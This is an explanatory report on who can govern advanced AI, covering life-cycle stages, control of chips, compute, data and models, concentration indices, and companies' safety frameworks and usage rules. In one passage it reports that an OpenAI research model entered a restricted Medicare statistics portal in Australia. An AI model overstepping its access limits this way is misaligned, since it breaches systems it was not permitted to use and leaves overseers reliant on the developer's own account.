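# Who can govern advanced AI: control of chips, computing power, data and models, and what it means to depend on others' rules

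## The AI life cycle, its inputs and what it takes to govern them

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. ChatGPT is the best-known example. A few companies build the most capable systems, and most of their users live under governments that those companies do not answer to. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* describes AI governance as the "norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions" that affect how people research, develop, deploy and use AI.

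Who can govern an AI system depends a good deal on the stage of its life cycle. The cycle begins with the supply of chips and the collection of data, continues through training, testing, release, use and monitoring, and ends with the system's withdrawal. Each stage needs inputs, chiefly chips, computing power, data and existing models. Different organizations, often in different countries, hold these inputs.

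### The stages and what each one uses

AI models depend on computing power, which depends on chips, which in turn depend on electricity and refined minerals (Akimitsu, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Companies such as Nvidia design the specialized processors, or accelerators, that AI needs, and foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, manufacture them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how manufacturers stack memory dies close to the processor and join the parts in one package, a step that now determines speed, power use and how many working units are produced. Some of these steps have very few suppliers, and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

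Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Analysts also count compute in equivalents of a reference chip. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A leading AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second. At perfect efficiency, one such chip would need about 3,200 years to complete a run of that size, and 100,000 chips would need about twelve days. This is why developers train the largest models in big data centers, and why many of them rent the capacity from a compute provider.

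The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a model into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. Collecting data takes a lot of labor. Developers and data workers gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a form a model can learn from.

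Pre-training comes next and uses the most compute. Over weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly its internal parts connect. Whoever has the weights and enough compute can run the model. Post-training then adapts this base model to particular purposes. It takes less compute and more human work, such as rating the model's answers. Existing models are also an input at this stage. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which costs far less than reaching the same ability from scratch.

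Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then combine the model with other software into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat interface, web access and content filters. A regulator's rule about filters binds whoever assembles the system, which may not be the firm that trained the model.

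How a company releases a model determines much of what anyone can do later. The company may use the model only internally. It may offer API access, in which customers send requests over the internet and receive answers while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can then record what customers ask, refuse some requests, change the model or close an account. Or the company may publish the weights, making the model open-weight, so that anyone can download it and run it without the developer's continuing permission. Researchers and poorer institutions benefit a good deal from this, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it without a provider monitoring them.

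Use consumes compute again each time someone sends the model a request. Monitoring relies on records of that use, and developers apply what they learn to updates. Withdrawal gets less attention than the other stages, although some accounts of the life cycle, including *Data and AI governance* (2025), cover decommissioning. A provider can withdraw a model offered through an API by switching it off, but withdrawing an open-weight model would require persuading everyone with a copy to delete it.

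### Authority, knowledge and means

Governance capacity is the combination of legal authority, knowledge and practical means that lets an actor set a rule for an AI system and enforce it. These three parts follow *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (Black, 2002), which borrows from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things) the idea that any system of control must be able to set standards, gather information and modify behavior. For example, a thermostat that has a target temperature and a thermometer but no connection to the boiler cannot control the heating.

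Under Black's definition, a sustained attempt to change others' behavior according to a standard counts as regulation even if it fails. The number of AI laws a country has passed is therefore weak evidence of what it can govern. Black also did not limit regulation to states, which is relevant to AI because companies set rules too. Their authority comes from property and contract. A company's terms of service can define the research that customers may do with a model, how long the company keeps their data and when it may suspend an account. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) calls this private governance.

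In practice, a public body often has some of the three parts without the others. A health ministry may have the legal power to forbid hospitals to use an unsafe AI system. But if the hospitals reach the model through an API, the ministry can examine only the answers they receive. The developer keeps the weights, the training data and the results of internal tests, so the ministry has to rely largely on what the developer tells it when deciding what is unsafe. Sometimes what is missing is capacity within the public body itself. As Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?*, regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

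In 2026, Australia depended on a foreign company to learn that an AI model had entered one of its government portals. A research model belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The prime minister dated the access to June 18. OpenAI notified the responsible agency twelve weeks later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported the prime minister's complaint about the delay. OpenAI said its own review had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Nobody disputed that Australia could make rules for the portal, but it also depended on OpenAI's account of how far the model had got.

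An overseer can also lack the means to act. Tran imagines a hospital whose oversight committee has the authority to suspend an AI system, but which has no safe way to keep the service going without it. The committee may know what is wrong and the order would be lawful, but it would harm patients. In a second imagined hospital, moving to another system is technically easy, but no responsible body is required to consider a well-founded complaint. The first case will probably become more common as AI spreads. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) treats a technology as infrastructure once others organize their work around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption. The formal power to switch it off still exists at that point, but using it would cause that disruption.

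Some actors have only part of what it takes to govern AI. A cloud company can cut off a customer's servers within minutes but may have little idea what the customer's model does. Ethics staff inside an AI company may recognize a risk without having any say over the release. University researchers are free to question a company's claims about its newest model, but Marciniak argues that many lack the compute to reproduce or test them.

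*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) assigns provisions from voluntary American guidance, the European Union's AI Act and an international management standard to stages of the life cycle, and sorts them by effect. Some provisions produce evidence, such as duties to document, log and report. Others shape decisions, such as which data to select or where to limit what a system may do. A reporting duty informs a regulator, but it changes the developer's choices only if someone with the authority and means to act on the report does so.

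### Ownership, access and jurisdiction

Owning an input to AI, having access to it, and having jurisdiction over its owner are different things. The owner decides who may use the input and can take it back. Someone with access uses it on the owner's terms, for as long as the owner allows. A state with jurisdiction over the owner has a legal claim to give the owner orders, whether or not the state can use the input itself. Public debate often conflates the three by treating a country's data centers as a measure of its control over AI.

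A developer that owns no chips can train a large model on chips rented from a cloud company, so control over cloud access can become a bottleneck separate from ownership further up the supply chain. Moving an essential service to another cloud provider is also hard. According to Tran, programmers may have to rewrite applications for a different interface, transfer large datasets, replace the services that check identities and monitor for faults, and rebuild the assets used for fine-tuning, while staff learn a new set of tools. A state can therefore have full legal jurisdiction over a service and still have no practical way to change its provider.

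A state can claim jurisdiction on more than one basis. The territorial principle covers what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there, and the nationality principle covers its own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, apply both principles to data centers and find that the country that hosts the building, the country where the operator has its headquarters and the country whose residents' data sit on the machines may each claim authority over the same site. Whether any of these claims becomes control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. This matters in practice because American companies operate about half, by investment, of the data center projects outside the United States that the study covers.

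Many states have little AI computing infrastructure on their territory over which to claim authority. IT Pro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found AI chips in the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers) of only 33 countries. A government that does host data centers may still share authority over what is inside them. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) describes the Canadian government's warning that foreign law may apply to cloud data wherever the servers are. France's cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services partly on their protection against other countries' laws.

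### One model, from the chip to a user abroad

OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, can serve as an example of many commercial models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the kind of accelerators such a model needs. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. A cloud provider such as Microsoft buys the finished hardware and installs it in data centers. OpenAI rents capacity there, trains the model and keeps the weights. Suppose a hospital in Toronto then uses GPT-5 to summarize patients' notes, through a tool that a Canadian software firm built on OpenAI's API.

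Microsoft owns the chips in this chain. OpenAI has access to them and owns the model, and the hospital has access to the model's answers. Canada has jurisdiction over the hospital and the software firm, and over any data center in Canada that handles the requests. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. If Canadian officials distrust the tool, they can order the hospital to stop using it, but they cannot make OpenAI retrain the model through orders to the hospital. They may also find it hard to learn how OpenAI trained it.

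Real supply chains are more complicated than this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organizations. It describes a network in which one firm may supply another in one deal and buy from it in the next, and in which users' data flow back to developers. The map leaves out private deals not recorded in public documents, so an official may be unable to find out from open sources which organizations a hospital's system depends on.

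For a commercial model whose weights stay with the developer, the positions at each stage look roughly like this:

| Stage | Who can see what happens | Who can set rules | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Designers, foundries, toolmakers and their large customers | The states where these firms have their headquarters or factories | A supplier without a substitute; a state that can block its exports |
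| Data collection | The developer and its data suppliers | The developer's home state; states whose residents' data the developer collects; data owners, by contract | The developer; data owners who can withhold material |
| Training | The developer; the cloud owner, for the amount of compute | The developer's home state; the state that hosts the data center | The developer; the cloud owner |
| Testing | The developer and the outside testers it admits | The developer's home state; states that make tests a condition of sale | The developer, by holding the model back |
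| Release | The public, for products on sale; the developer alone, for internal use | The developer's home state; states where it sells | The developer; a state, within its own market |
| Use | The user, for its own requests; the provider, for traffic through the API | The user's state; the provider, through its terms of service | The user; the provider; the cloud owner |
| Monitoring | The provider; users, for faults they notice | The provider's home state; states that require incident reports | The provider, by ending its checks |
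| Withdrawal | The provider; users, once the service changes | The provider's home state; the user's state, within its territory | The provider, by keeping the service running |

The user's state gains most of its influence at release and use, after the developer has chosen the data and trained and tested the model. Open weights change the lower rows of the table, because only the person running a copy can see how that copy is used and stop it. The developer could do both if it offered the model through an API.

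There are five views about who governs advanced AI or could govern it. The first is that the companies already do, because they make the decisions at most stages. The second is that the companies' home states do, because they can give the companies orders. The third is that public bodies could govern it through the small number of firms that supply compute. The fourth is that regulators of large markets will set terms without owning any inputs. The fifth is that dependent countries must build or pool capacity of their own. These views disagree about whether outsiders can check what the companies tell them, how long control of the inputs will last, and what those who live under others' rules can rely on.

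## Who owns the chips, computing power, data and models

All five views start from the same facts about who holds the inputs to AI, though most of these facts are estimates. The largest chip owners publish their total capital spending but not how much of it goes on AI chips, so researchers estimate that amount from suppliers' accounts, customs records and market surveys. Hardly anyone has measured who controls data.

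### How concentrated each layer is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market. A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large suppliers most of the weight, so a firm with 40% of the market adds 1,600 points while a firm with 4% adds only 16. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which corresponds to about five and a half equal firms.

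Akimitsu applies the index to each layer of AI supply, with values as of July 2026:

| Layer | What the shares measure | Leading share | HHI | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Activity on one routing service, by provider | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Revenue from cloud infrastructure, by firm | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor | Market share, by firm | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
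| Advanced packaging | Market share, by firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography, the printing of the finest circuits | Supply of machines, by firm | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | Production, by country | 99% (China) | about 9,800 | 1 |

Concentration is modest among the well-known companies and severe among their suppliers. Most research and competition inquiries have looked at model developers, where Akimitsu finds the least concentration. Competition law also has little reach further up the supply chain. An American agency can block a merger between two cloud companies, but it cannot create a second maker of lithography machines or give orders to a Chinese refinery.

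The last row, unlike the others, measures concentration by country. An index near 9,800 means that almost all gallium comes from China, however many Chinese companies produce it. China dominates such minerals more because companies built refineries there than because of its geology. For example, it holds about a third of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite.

Akimitsu also works out how a dominant supplier could use its position. A 1% rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the finished product by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would make the chip cost about 0.1% more, which no buyer would notice. But the chip can't be made without gallium. Suppliers of essential inputs that make up a small share of the cost therefore have little to gain by charging more, and their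 real threat is to stop selling. China required export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

The quality of these numbers varies a lot by row. The gallium figure comes from official American statistics. The memory and packaging shares are estimates from the market trackers Counterpoint Research and TrendForce. The cloud figure, from Synergy Research Group, covers revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including the servers behind ordinary websites, so it is only a stand-in for AI compute. The figure for model use is the weakest because it comes from a single day's shares on OpenRouter, a service software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. It excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses, such as banks, that have their own contracts with a model developer.

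Akimitsu also squares only the shares of named suppliers, which makes each index a lower bound. The packaging score of 8,100 is TSMC's 90% squared, and it would be 8,200 if one rival held the other 10%. Errors of this size hardly affect the overall pattern, since TSMC's share would have to fall from 90% to below 38% for packaging to look as open as the cloud market. Model use's place at the bottom of the scale is much less certain, because a sample that included ChatGPT's users could give a quite different result.

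### Who owns the computing power

Cloud revenue is a poor guide to who owns AI chips, partly because some of the biggest owners use many of their chips themselves instead of renting them out. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, estimates ownership directly. By its count, the five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 25%, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

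To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One of Google's newer chips has a rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. On this scale, Google had around 5 million at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold worldwide. The conversion uses figures from specification sheets, but real performance also depends on the task.

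Estimating who owns the chips takes more guesswork. Nvidia makes most of them, and it has told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. If Meta had kept buying 11% of Nvidia's output, the share of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, during a rush to build AI data centers. Epoch found this implausible and raised Meta's share of Nvidia's output to about 13%. Epoch assigns all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those companies, and all of Huawei's chips to China.

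The 71% could easily be off by several percentage points, but the gap between the hyperscalers and everyone else is so wide that an error is unlikely to change who leads. The figure's date is a better reason for caution. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google-designed chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about two-fifths of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. Google may not own all of the new chips, because Broadcom, which supplies them, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

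Spending suggests that the hyperscalers' holdings will keep growing, though it does not show their share. Chen (2026) calculates in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers was 26.8 cents per dollar of this spending, down from 33.2 cents three quarters before. Nvidia's accounts, which Epoch's method relies on, are therefore becoming a less complete record of what the hyperscalers buy.

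Orders placed now will also determine who has chips later. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that chip production has become the limit on how fast anyone can add compute, and that new factories take years to build. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, have committed nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory, and Google has committed the most, at $811 billion (Shilov, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, 2026). A government or university that wants chips has to wait behind these orders.

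Public bodies used to hold a much larger share of AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones.

### The claim that two countries hold 90%

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* opens with the statement that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. At first sight this conflicts with an estimate that Chinese companies own about 5%. The two numbers count different things:

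| Estimate | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, end of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% | Chips by the company that owns them, wherever they are |
| Clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Large groups of chips by the country where they stand, whoever owns them |
| Customs and production data, 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Chips by the country where they end up |

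The 90% comes from the middle row. CNAS took it from Epoch AI, which found that about three-quarters of the computing performance of known clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. A Microsoft data center in Sweden would count as Swedish in that row and as Microsoft's in the row above.

Epoch AI compiled its cluster data from news articles, company announcements and existing lists. Its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the data cover 10–20% of the computing power in such clusters worldwide. They cover 43% of Meta's computing power, under 4% of Google's own chips and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. National shares calculated from this sample depend heavily on which companies announce their data centers.

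Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, draws on customs records and China's own chip production. It puts the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, or 82% together. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the method works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so researchers can start tracing them there. The same article puts the American share of new computing power at 78% in the first half of 2026. It also gives China 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% by performance, because Chinese buyers rely more on slower chips. The 82% estimate is preferable to the 90% one, which is older and rests on a small sample, but both support the claim that most countries have very little computing power.

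China's share still differs between the first and last rows. The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total through 2025.

The choice between counting companies and counting countries changes the HHI dramatically. As an illustration, give Google its 25% and suppose that the other four hyperscalers split the remaining 46% equally, at 11.5% each. In an index by firm they contribute

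25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154.

Even if a single company owned everything else, the index would stay just under 2,000, the score for five firms of equal size. If owners are grouped by home state instead, the five companies count together as American. Their shares combine to 71%, which puts the index at 71² = 5,041 at least, since other American companies own chips too. The company index offers some reassurance to anyone who fears a corporate monopoly, but the index by home state is more relevant to a government in Nairobi or Brasília that worries about American law.

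### Who uses the compute, and on what terms

The companies that develop the best-known models own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented compute to the cloud company rather than the tenant, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. The hyperscalers also rent from others. Meta has signed deals to rent compute from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller firms and passes it on to its own customers.

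Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates who was using the chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power, enough for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the compute then in operation. Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, these three companies used somewhat less than half of the world total. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models and systems such as those that choose advertisements on Instagram.

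Epoch calls these estimates tentative. They depend partly on the delay between when a chip is sold and when it starts running. If the delay is three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025; if it is six months, only about 12 million were. A longer delay increases the developers' estimated share. Nobody outside Google knows exactly how it divides its chips between its own laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

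The developers' share of the world's compute is probably rising. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach 40% in two and a half years. They would still rent most of that compute unless they carry out their plans to buy their own chips.

Rental contracts therefore matter as much as ownership. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American competition agencies, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The commission had ordered the companies to provide information about terms that were not public. The cloud companies had received shares in the developers or in their revenue, some rights to be consulted, and some exclusivity. The developers had also agreed to spend a large part of the investment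 on their investors' own cloud services, which returns much of the money to the investors as sales.

The staff thought that these deals could make it expensive for a developer to change its cloud provider, and could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers. They also noted that a cloud partner might see technical and business information unavailable to its rivals. Competition lawyers disagree on how to classify such partnerships. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) describes one interpretation, that the partnerships achieve in practice what a takeover would.

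Events since then fit that reading less well. OpenAI has signed with Google and Amazon, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave as a supplier. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by its direct competitor xAI, and part of a second site. A developer that rents from several companies is harder for any one of them to control, although Microsoft, Amazon and Google still rent computing power to a large part of the industry.

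### Who controls the data

Akimitsu counts data among the inputs to a model but gives no index for it, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one. Unlike a chip, a text such as Wikipedia can be used by many companies at once, and shares of ownership mean little when many companies hold the same material. The amount of text is also a poor measure of its value, because a model may learn more from a thousand pages of worked mathematics than from a million pages of advertisements.

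On the open web, whoever runs a website controls the material on it. The owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated collectors to stay away, but this works only if the collectors' operators choose to comply. The owner can also block collectors by technical means, put the material behind a login, sue or sell a license. Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, in deals to which those users were not parties. News Corp has licensed its newspapers to OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles and later licensed its work to Amazon.

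Licensing probably favors the large developers, who can afford it. When a site's owner blocks access, early developers benefit, because a company that copied the site in 2020 still has its copy. The size of both effects is unclear, since the parties to licensing deals rarely publish the full terms and developers seldom list what they trained on.

Companies with popular products also hold data that no one else can collect. Google has its users' searches and the videos on YouTube, and Meta has posts from Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI has its users' conversations with ChatGPT, which show where the model failed and what people wanted instead. Hospitals, banks and governments hold valuable records too, but they generally have a duty to protect them and few ways to train a model on them. A health ministry may therefore control data that developers want, and such data is one of the few inputs that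 a country without chips can withhold.

Marty and Warin argue that data and compute, more than talent or clever design, now determine who can compete. In their account, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that matched much stronger rivals with less compute in January 2025, eased this constraint but did not remove it. They also present the opposing view of Abbott and Marar, who think start-ups can get enough from open data and data markets. Better algorithms and artificially generated data reduce the amount of data a developer needs, and a small model trained on the right material can beat a bigger one.

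The record gives some support to Abbott and Marar. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the front of the field without owning a search engine or a social network. But both needed a great deal of rented compute, which suggests that compute has been the harder barrier. That may change as developers use up the good public text and privately held material becomes more valuable.

European competition law gives companies only a limited claim on a dominant rival's data and computing power. Under the EU Court of Justice's 1998 Bronner judgment, a dominant firm may have to share a facility if competitors cannot operate without it. Marty and Warin think that data and computing power fall short of this test because a competitor without them can still offer a product, though a worse one. They call such inputs "quasi-essential". A more recent judgment, on Google's Android Auto, may make it easier for a rival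 to win an access order if it could not otherwise offer a service of the same quality.

Governments have so far put their effort elsewhere: data projects make up only 9% of the national AI projects that CNAS tracks.

### Who owns the models, and why there may be fewer owners

The developer normally owns the weights of its model. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025 in Epoch's records, 79 from Chinese organizations and 68 from American ones. The concentration index by developer was around 490, equivalent to about twenty firms with equal shares. Calculated by country, it would be about 4,000 from the Chinese and American shares alone. A count of releases gives a minor model the same weight as a leading one, so it is a better measure of how many organizations can build such systems than of who builds the best ones.

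The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to who leads the field. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models. Anthropic may be absent from the list only because nobody could make an estimate. Information about hardware is also limited. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information on the chips used for at least 40% of top models.

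Several economists expect the number of owners to shrink. Akimitsu credits the most rigorous version of the argument to Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who find that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market for large general-purpose models toward concentration. Economies of scale arise because training is a large one-time cost, while each use costs little. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering each request costs a tenth of a cent. A company that serves a billion requests has to recover just over a dollar on each, while one that serves a trillion needs only a fifth of a cent. The smaller company cannot compete with that price unless its model is much better or much cheaper to train. Economies of scope arise because the same model can draft contracts, write software and tutor children, so the developer spreads the cost of training over many markets.

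This argument describes a tendency, and the low index for model use shows that the tendency is not yet complete. The argument also assumes that the fixed cost stays high. Each new generation of models makes the previous one less valuable, which gives a challenger another chance but also forces the leader to pay for training again. Cheap open-weight models also work against the tendency, since a company that uses someone else's weights avoids most of the training cost.

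### Why concentration is not proof of power

A high market share means that buyers currently have few sellers to choose from, but the seller may still be unable to dictate terms to them. Akimitsu, drawing on the economist Carl Shapiro, warns that a dominant firm may have little freedom to raise its price if competitors can enter easily or its customers are powerful. A firm may also have grown large because it is better at the job. TSMC dominates packaging almost completely, but a few very large customers buy much of its output, and it would suffer badly if they left.

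A company can also lose more than it gains by using its power. xAI would like to beat Anthropic's models, and it could in principle shut Anthropic out of Colossus 1, subject to their contract. But xAI would lose a tenant that pays billions of dollars a year, and other customers would be more hesitant to rent from it. Anthropic would lose about 300,000 H100-equivalents at a time when replacements are scarce. Which company has power over the other depends on how quickly each could find another partner, which market shares do not measure.

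A low HHI doesn't show that customers who have already built a service on one supplier can easily leave, because it describes the choices open to a new customer. A dozen companies compete to serve frontier models, but the hospital in Toronto from the earlier example uses one of them and faces something close to a monopoly until it has done the work of switching. For existing customers like the hospital, the time and cost of switching are a better measure, but nobody collects this data across the industry.

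## The view that the companies already govern

A customer who can't easily leave a supplier has to accept the supplier's terms. In advanced AI, the developer decides when a model is ready, which requests it refuses, which countries may use it and when to close an account. People who hold the first of the five views conclude that the companies already govern AI, whatever laws parliaments pass.

The best-known version of this view is *The AI power paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection. The paper describes an emerging "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that once belonged to states. Outside China, Bremmer and Suleyman wrote, a handful of companies control what AI models can do and who may use them, how and where. These companies guard their algorithms and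 computing power so closely that they alone understand most of what they are building. Governments did regulate social media, at least in Europe, but only after a decade or more, and AI changes faster. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore expected private businesses to determine AI's path for at least a few years, "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do".

They did not think private rules were enough, and they called voluntary pledges no substitute for binding law. They also wanted AI companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements. Suleyman's company stood to gain from taking part, which is a reason to judge their description of the companies' power separately from their proposals.

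The claim has since become more modest. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) notes that states have responded to it with programs of their own. Bremmer revised it in 2025 in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. His strongest example of corporate power was the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online in 2022. Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. But Bremmer also describes Washington and Beijing taking back control through export bans and industrial policy, and some technology leaders moving into government. He still thinks companies write the rules of the digital world, but he now sees the American ones merging with the state.

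### The rules that companies write

Companies set out their AI rules in several kinds of document. The company writes each one and can usually revise it alone. The documents differ in what they decide and in what someone who objects can do:

| Document | What it decides | Who can change it | Where someone affected can turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Whether a model is safe enough to release, and with which safeguards | The developer's leadership | Nobody, under the framework itself |
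| Behavior rules | What the model refuses and how it answers | The developer; customers can adjust behavior within its limits | The developer, by complaint |
| Usage policy | What customers may do with the model | The developer; very large customers can negotiate | The developer's own appeals process; a court, for breach of contract |
| List of served countries and owners | Who may become a customer | The developer | The developer; those it excludes have no contract to enforce |
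| Cloud terms of service | What customers, including AI developers, may do on rented computers | The cloud company | The cloud company; a court, for breach of contract |

A developer's safety framework lists the dangerous abilities the developer tests for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards it must have in place before releasing a model with those abilities. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The developer generally runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. It can also lower the standard. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

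A company's decision about who can use its model can affect whole industries. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave access only to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies so that they could repair their own systems first, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Anthropic chose these companies, and other firms had to wait.

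OpenAI's Model Spec is the best-known set of behavior rules for AI models. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Users can steer a model only within boundaries that OpenAI sets. The new form may well produce better answers, but it also makes the rules harder for outsiders to apply, because it is easier to show that a model broke a specific rule than that it showed too little care.

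Public complaint sometimes works as an appeal against a company's decision. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards that passed risky requests to an older and weaker model. Users were told about the switch unless the system flagged them as possibly distilling Fable into a model of their own. AI researchers objected that Anthropic was misleading its users and holding back open research. Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible on June 11. The Stimson Center credits the company with good intentions but warns that less friendly companies could use the same methods to control what answers people receive. Anthropic also cares what AI researchers think of it, which gave them an advantage that most users lack.

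An AI company's list of the countries it serves can be more restrictive than the law requires. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that American export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of software. OpenAI nevertheless began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already restricted access by location, also excluded companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from places it does not serve, such as China. A software company in Singapore can therefore lose access to Claude if a Chinese firm buys 51% of its shares, even if neither the company nor Singapore has changed its practices.

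### Anthropic and the Pentagon

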